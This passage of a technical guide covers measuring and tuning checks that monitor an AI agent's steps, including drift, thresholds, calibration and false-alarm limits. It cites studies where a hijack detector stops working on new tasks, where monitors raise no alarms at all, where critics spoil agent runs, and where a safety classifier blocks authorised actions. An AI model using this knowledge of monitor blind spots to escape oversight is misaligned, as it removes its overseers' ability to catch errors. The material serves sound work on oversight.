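| Check's false-reject rate doubles | 5.5% | 29% | 4% |
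| Check's sensitivity halves | 2.8% | 29% | 2% |

Precision falls to 29% in three of the rows. The false-reject rate shows which row is the one where the check has started rejecting more good steps. But the second and last rows match in every column, so nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the agent is making fewer errors or the check is missing more of them.

This could happen with a real detector. Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on AgentDrift and then applied it to AgentDojo, where it flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Its false-reject rate was only about three points higher than on AgentDrift, and at a 2% attack rate its overall flag rate would have been about two points higher. But its sensitivity fell from 77% to 22.5%, so a flagged run was about as likely to have been hijacked as an unflagged one.

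A monthly routine can catch most of these changes:

1. Record the flag rate for each task type, and start a new series whenever the agent's model, the check or its instructions change. Also record the share of tool calls that go to tools the check didn't encounter in training, which gives a warning before anyone has labelled a step.
2. Label a fixed number of randomly chosen flags from each task type, for example 50, and use the precision and flag rate to calculate the false-reject rate.
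3. Run the check on a fixed set of old steps with known answers, such as 100 wrong and 100 correct ones. If its verdicts change by more than a repeated run would explain, the check itself has changed, perhaps because a vendor updated the model behind it.
4. Add recently confirmed errors to a separate test set, including misses that customers reported, and measure how many the check catches.

With three task types, the second item takes 150 labels a month, 50 for each type, or about 12 hours at five minutes per label. For form filling, if the true false-reject rate is 2%, an estimate from 50 labels would fall between about 1.5% and 2.5%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling. The estimate for lookups is even more precise, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. For multi-file edits, the range is about 0.8% to 3.2%, because only about nine of the 50 flags would be false alarms.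 Edits therefore need more labels, and calculating their false-reject rate also requires a rough base rate, because 10% of edit steps are wrong.

If the false-reject rate is stable and the check still catches recent errors, the base rate has probably changed, and the corrections for label shift are reasonable. If either has changed, the team should measure the check's error rates again before estimating anything from its flag rate. The sensitivity estimate is still the least reliable part of this routine, because it includes only the recent errors that somebody found. Labeling a few randomly chosen passed steps each month could at least reveal a large group of missed errors.

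### How finely to divide the tasks

Narrower task types describe the work better but leave fewer labels for each type. With 150 labels and three types, the precision estimate for form filling has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 30 types, each gets five labels. If two of the five flags are real errors, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 5% to 85%.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one estimate for everything and a separate estimate for each type. Each type's estimate moves towards the overall average, and it moves further if the type has few labels:

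estimate = (real errors among labelled flags + m × average precision) / (labelled flags + m)

The number m sets the strength of the pull. If the types' true precisions follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions, then

m = average × (1 − average) / variance − 1

Suppose the agent fills in 20 kinds of form, and the check's precision averages 45% across them, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then m is 10. If one of five labelled flags on expense forms is a real error, the raw precision is 20% and the partially pooled estimate is 37%. If 20 of 100 labelled flags are real errors, the raw precision is still 20%, but the estimate is 22% because the 100 labels count for more than the average.

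Pooling is useful only among task types that are reasonably similar. For lookups, form filling and edits, with precisions of 7%, 45% and 82%, the formula gives an m of about 1, so pooling improves each type's estimate very little.

The false-reject rate may be a better quantity to pool, because it doesn't depend directly on how often the agent makes mistakes. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a precision for each task type from its own flag rate:

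precision = 1 − F × (1 − π) / r

A team can estimate the share of flags that are real errors in a new task type before labelling anything. If the check flags 6% of steps and its false-reject rate there is the usual 2%, about two-thirds of the flags are real errors. But if the false-reject rate is really 4%, only about a third are. Differences of this size are plausible, since in the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier blocked about 33% of authorised restarts but only 11% of authorised job cancellations.

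Some signals change direction between tasks. Naagarajan and Streif found that failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. A check that relies on run length shouldn't use the same estimate for both tasks.

Partial pooling can also hide an unusual base rate in a rare task type, because the type has too few labels to outweigh the average. For payments or deletions, where a hidden problem could do a lot of damage, labeling more examples of that type is safer than relying on data from other types.

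## Choosing a threshold by the cost of each mistake

A team with an adjustable check has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more error. This decision is much easier if the team can put a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose a wrong ledger entry that the check misses costs $50 to sort out later, a false alarm wastes $2 of an accountant's time, and fixing a flagged error costs nothing.

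Let p be the probability that a particular entry is wrong. Passing it costs 50p dollars on average, and flagging it costs 2(1 − p). Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 2/52, or 3.85%. The check should therefore flag an entry that is 95% likely to be correct. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this rule. He gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate. The threshold is 50% only when the two mistakes are equally bad, and it can also be higher. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through a case where a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, which puts the threshold at 80%.

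The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because p already includes it. It appears in the odds form of the rule, which uses the likelihood ratio of an entry's score (how many times more common that score is among wrong entries than among correct ones). The check should flag the entry when

likelihood ratio of the score > (1 − π) / π × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

With the ledger's costs, the score needs a likelihood ratio of about 4 at a 1% base rate and 40 at 0.1%. An agent that does several types of task therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

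### The three operating points in dollars

These are the costs per 10,000 entries for the classifier's three operating points:

| Base rate | No check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,000 | **$3,150** | $5,380 | $10,038 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $2,230 | **$1,396** | $2,040 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $2,023 | $500 | **$240** |

At a 1% base rate, B misses 20 errors ($1,000) and raises 198 false alarms ($396). It is the cheapest option even though 71% of its alarms are false. If the company insisted that most alarms be true, it would choose C and pay $644 more. At a 0.1% base rate, B costs as much as having no check, and A costs four times as much.

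On average, a flag saves more than it costs if precision is above 3.85%. At a 1% base rate, A's precision is 8.8%, yet A costs $834 more than B because the difference in cost between two operating points depends on the flags that only one of them raises. Moving from C to B adds 20 caught errors and 178 false alarms, so about 10% of the extra flags are true and the move is worthwhile. Moving from B to A adds 15 caught errors and 792 false alarms. Only 1.9% of those extra flags are true, which is below 3.85%, so they cost more than they save.

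By the same comparison, setting C is cheapest at base rates from about 0.01% to 0.36%, B from 0.36% to 2.1%, and A from 2.1% to 42%. Above 42%, the accountants should open everything.

Treating repairs as free is convenient but slightly wrong, because an accountant spends $2 opening an entry whether or not it contains an error. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, but the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same in both cases. The table measures the first cost against the profit the bank could have made and the second against doing nothing. Charging $2 for every flag raises the ledger's threshold from 3.85% to 4% and B's cost at a 1% base rate from $1,396 to $1,556. B is still the best choice at that base rate, but at 0.1% it becomes slightly worse than no check.

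Costs can also vary from entry to entry. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount. If missing a wrong payment likewise costs the company the full payment, the threshold is 9% for a $20 payment and 0.02% for a $10,000 payment. At a 1% base rate, an accountant would open every $10,000 payment unless the check gave very strong evidence that it was correct. Many companies already treat large payments this way.

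### Why the scores need calibration

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so p has to be a real probability. If scores are calibrated, about 4% of the entries that score 0.04 are wrong. A classifier can rank entries perfectly without its scores being calibrated.

Suppose the ledger classifier was trained on entries, half of which were wrong, and its scores are accurate for that set. At a 1% base rate, the earlier correction for a changed base rate turns a score of about 80% into a real probability of 3.85%, so a team that wants a 3.85% threshold should set it at about 80% on the uncorrected score. If the team applied 3.85% directly to the uncorrected score, it would flag every entry with a likelihood ratio above 0.04, which is probably most of the ledger.

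Elkan noted that some classifiers rank well but give extreme probabilities, and he recommended finding their threshold by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the total cost at each candidate threshold on a validation set and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The validation set must have the base rate expected in use, or its examples must be weighted to match that rate; otherwise, the chosen threshold will be for the wrong base rate.

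*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a classifier used for a single decision needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, because above and below it only the ordering of scores matters. But the team then has to recalibrate whenever the base rate or the costs of mistakes change.

Another option is to build the costs into training, such as by giving errors more weight. Elkan argued that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and Martin, 2025) gives another reason for caution, an economic model in which common adjustments for cost give a classifier the right incentive when it chooses a label but can weaken its incentive to learn.

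### When a flag can fail to help or can do damage

The ledger example assumes that an accountant fixes every flagged error and leaves every correct entry alone. Many checks instead send the step back to the agent, which may repeat the error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let ρ be the probability that an intervention repairs a flagged error, and σ the probability that it spoils a flagged correct step. The change in the share of correct steps is

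gain = π × S × ρ − (1 − π) × F × σ

Suppose the agent redoes every flagged ledger entry, and this fixes half of the flagged errors but spoils 5% of the flagged correct entries. At a 1% base rate, B leaves about 30 fewer wrong entries per 10,000 than no check would. A catches more errors than B but leaves two more wrong entries than no check would. At a 0.1% base rate, B also makes the ledger worse, adding about six wrong entries per 10,000.

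In Claude Code's auto mode, a mistaken block usually just leads to a retry, so both the harm from a false alarm and σ are probably low. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which both were much higher. Its full title adds that accurate failure prediction "does not imply effective failure prevention".

The researchers trained a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) as a critic that predicts after each step whether the agent will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from question-answering and assistant tasks, labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. On tasks outside its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.936. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tried both methods with and without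 calibrated scores, making four variants. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

They tested three agent models on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining facts), GAIA (30 assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks), and generally ran each task three times.

| Benchmark | Agent model | Success without critic | Change across the four variants, in points |
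|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −26.0 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

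No variant improved any model on HotPotQA or GAIA. Qwen gained 2.8 points on ALFWorld (p = 0.014), but this was the best result among four variants, and the researchers treat it only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

MiniMax's losses came partly from repeated interventions. The share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because the agent kept undoing and retrying until it ran out of steps. In all the spoiled runs that the researchers found, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. They suggest forbidding interventions that early. However, for Qwen on ALFWorld, a version that undid only later actions succeeded in 4.3% of runs, compared with 5.8% without a critic.

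Other changes to the critic didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried six thresholds for Qwen on HotPotQA, and the best, 0.7, still gave 54% success, compared with 57% without the critic. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one.

### Was the critic accurate?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to being interrupted. Their figures suggest that the critic was not accurate at the threshold they used. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs with Qwen, it intervened at least three times on 78 tasks. Qwen failed only 42 of the 100 tasks without the critic, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded. Its false-reject rate per run was therefore at least 62%, even though its AUROC on Qwen's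 steps was 0.98.

The researchers also estimated the effect of perfect prediction by counting interventions only on runs that would otherwise have failed. On HotPotQA, success would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. They emphasise how low this ceiling is, and it does show that interrupting these agents repairs few failures. But for MiniMax, removing the false alarms would turn a loss of 26 points into a gain of 4, so the critic's accuracy matters a great deal.

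Choosing the better of two finished runs can't spoil a run that is already correct, and it has a higher ceiling, between 6.7 and 11 points if every choice is right. But when the critic chose between a successful and a failed run of the same task, it was right for about 64% of 11 tasks with GLM and 25% of 8 tasks with Qwen.

### Testing an intervention before deployment

The researchers recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. Let r be the share of failed runs that the intervention repairs, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. These roughly correspond to Sρ and Fσ in the formula above. The intervention helps if the agent's failure rate is above d / (r + d).

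In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at about 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, above the threshold, and the full evaluation did show a gain. The pilot's evidence for a gain is weaker than it seems. If it ran each task three times, the percentages correspond to 16 repaired runs and 9 spoiled ones, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time if the intervention had no net effect. A pilot of this size is much better at detecting large harm, such as MiniMax's loss of 26 points.

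Within the pilot itself, the condition amounts to checking whether the intervention repaired more runs than it spoiled, which the two success rates already show. The separate values of r and d become useful when a team expects a different failure rate. If an intervention repairs 18% of failures, as perfect prediction would for Qwen on HotPotQA, and the agent fails only 1% of its runs, the intervention does net harm if it spoils more than 0.18% of successful runs. (The paper's pooled values of r and d are no help here, because they imply a net gain for Qwen and GLM where the success rates show losses.)

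### Setting a limit on false alarms

Some researchers avoid costs altogether by fixing the largest acceptable false-reject rate and catching as many errors as possible within it. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, do this for whole runs, using any model that scores an agent's progress after each step. Their method has four stages:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes, along with the score after each step, and split them into two sets.
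2. On the first set, fit a simple classifier for each step number that estimates the probability of failure from all the scores so far. Divide the resulting odds of failure by the overall odds of failure in the data. This gives the likelihood ratio of those scores.
3. On the second set, take only the successful runs and record the highest likelihood ratio that each one reached. Set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than the permitted share of future successful runs will ever exceed it.
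4. In use, update the likelihood ratio after each step and flag the run as soon as it exceeds the threshold.

Because the third stage uses each run's highest value, the limit applies to the whole run, however many steps it has. This prevents false alarms from accumulating over a long run, as they can with a per-step limit. The guarantee holds only if future successful runs resemble those in the second set, so a new model or new tools can invalidate it.

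The second set also needs at least 29 successful runs to give 95% confidence that the false-reject rate is at most 10%. For a 1% limit, it needs at least 299, the same number as in the rule of three. With fewer successful runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never flags anything.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics problems and questions, and the false-reject rate stayed within the limit on all of them. On HotPotQA with a 40% limit, the method flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Treating the model's raw scores as calibrated flagged 84% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones. At a 1% failure rate, the method's precision at that setting would be 2.5%, so a limit this loose makes sense only for agents that fail often. Using the method to stop failing runs early reduced token use by 16% on one mathematics dataset, but the agent's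 accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

A fixed limit doesn't account for how common errors are or what they cost. With a 2% limit on the ledger check, a team would choose B at every base rate. B is the cheapest choice at 1%, but it costs $260 more than C at 0.1% and $2,230 more than A at 5%. A limit is sensible when a team knows how many interruptions its users will tolerate but doesn't know what a miss costs. Setting the final threshold this way also requires labels only on successful runs, which are easy to find when failures are rare.

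### A limit that silences the check

A check can also meet its false-reject limit by never raising an alarm. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to warn of failure from the steps taken so far, and set its threshold for a 10% false-reject rate per run. Averaged over several warning horizons, it flagged 56% to 93% of failed runs before they ended, depending on the benchmark. Its false-reject rate on τ²-bench exceeded the limit, at 10.8% to 13.1%, because their method guarantees the limit only on average over possible calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues set a stricter threshold to make such overruns unlikely.

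For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained 48 finite automata, simple models that sort every partial run into one of a few states and give each state a single risk. The maximum number of states ranged from 8 to 64. At the same 10% limit, 25 of the 48 raised no alarm on any test run, including all 12 on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

This happened because the automata had so few risk levels. In a related automaton that the researchers examined closely, 36 of 301 successful calibration runs (12%) reached the highest-risk state. Flagging that state would have broken the 10% limit, and no threshold could flag only part of it, so the automaton flagged nothing. Yet about 88% of the partial runs in that state belonged to runs that failed within the next 32 steps. If that estimate is accurate, the cost rule would flag the state unless a false alarm was more than seven times as bad as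 a miss.

Model judges that give only a few round-number scores have the same problem. The Mistral judge in Naagarajan and Streif's test gave all 64 successful runs a score of 100, so any limit below 100% would have stopped it from flagging any run. Teams that set a limit should therefore also measure how many known errors the check catches at the resulting threshold.

### A fixed number of reviews

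Many companies haven't put a cost on each mistake or set a limit on false alarms, but they know how many flags their reviewers can check. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adapts the cost-based threshold to a limit on resources. The simplest approach is to rank the steps by expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, and review them from highest to lowest until the reviewers run out of time.

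Suppose the accountants can open 100 ledger entries a week at a 1% base rate. They would open C's 80 flags and then 20 of the 198 that B adds, catching about 62 errors at a total cost of roughly $1,976. Opening each further flag from B's group would save about $3.25 on average after the cost of the accountant's time, so the company can calculate whether extra reviewers are worth paying for. After all 278 of B's flags, opening the additional flags from A would lose about $1 each, so the accountants should leave those unopened even if they have time to spare.

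A fixed review capacity is most harmful when the agent's error rate rises. At an error rate of 5%, C flags 319 entries, 300 of them real errors. Accountants who still open only 100 flags catch about 94 errors, and their weekly report looks almost the same size as before. The company should count the unopened flags and decide in advance what happens to them. Holding an unreviewed payment until the next day is usually safer than letting it go through.

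### When nobody knows the costs

The $50 and $2 in the cost rule are guesses, but rough guesses are often enough. At a 1% base rate, with false alarms at $2, B is the cheapest of the three settings for any miss cost between about $18 and $106. The company needs a better estimate only if the miss cost could plausibly fall outside that range.

A net-benefit curve shows this for every cost ratio. The method, called decision curve analysis, comes from clinical research. For a threshold probability t, the net benefit is

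net benefit = πS − (1 − π)F × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The formula therefore counts caught errors and subtracts the false alarms, converted into an equivalent number of errors. Having no check gives zero. These are the values per 10,000 ledger entries at a 1% base rate:

| Threshold probability | False alarms as bad as one miss | A | B | C | Flag everything |
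|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 85 | 78 | 60 | 0 |
| 3.85% | 25 | 55 | 72 | 59 | −296 |
| 20% | 4 | −153 | 31 | 55 | −2,375 |

At the ledger's costs, B saves about $3,600 compared with having no check, which equals the value of 72 caught errors. C's value hardly changes across the table because it raises so few false alarms. A cautious company might therefore choose C, even though B is better at the company's best guess of the costs.

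*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) connects these curves to the Brier score, a common measure of how accurate predicted probabilities are. The Brier score equals a weighted average of a rescaled version of the curve, so comparing checks by that score implicitly averages over a range of costs.

Hand (2009) showed that comparing classifiers by AUROC also means assuming a distribution of costs, and a different one for each classifier. But the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm depends on the company's work, so it shouldn't change with the choice of classifier.

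### False alarms that become more expensive

The $2 price is also unlikely to stay constant. Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts, so an accountant who reviews many false alarms may start approving flagged errors too. Each additional false alarm would then cost more than the time spent on it, because it would also make the accountant less likely to notice the next real error.

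Suppose accountants recognise 90% of the real errors among C's 80 flags, 70% among B's 278, and 40% among A's 1,085. These percentages are invented, but they change the ranking at a 1% base rate:

| | Errors caught and fixed | Cost with perfect reviewers | Cost with tiring reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | $2,230 | $5,080 |
| B | 56 | $1,396 | $2,596 |
| C | 54 | $2,040 | $2,340 |

C is now the cheapest, and A costs more than having no check. B would still be better than C if the accountants recognised at least 77% of the real errors it flagged. A company can measure this share by planting a few known errors among the flags and counting how many the accountants correct.
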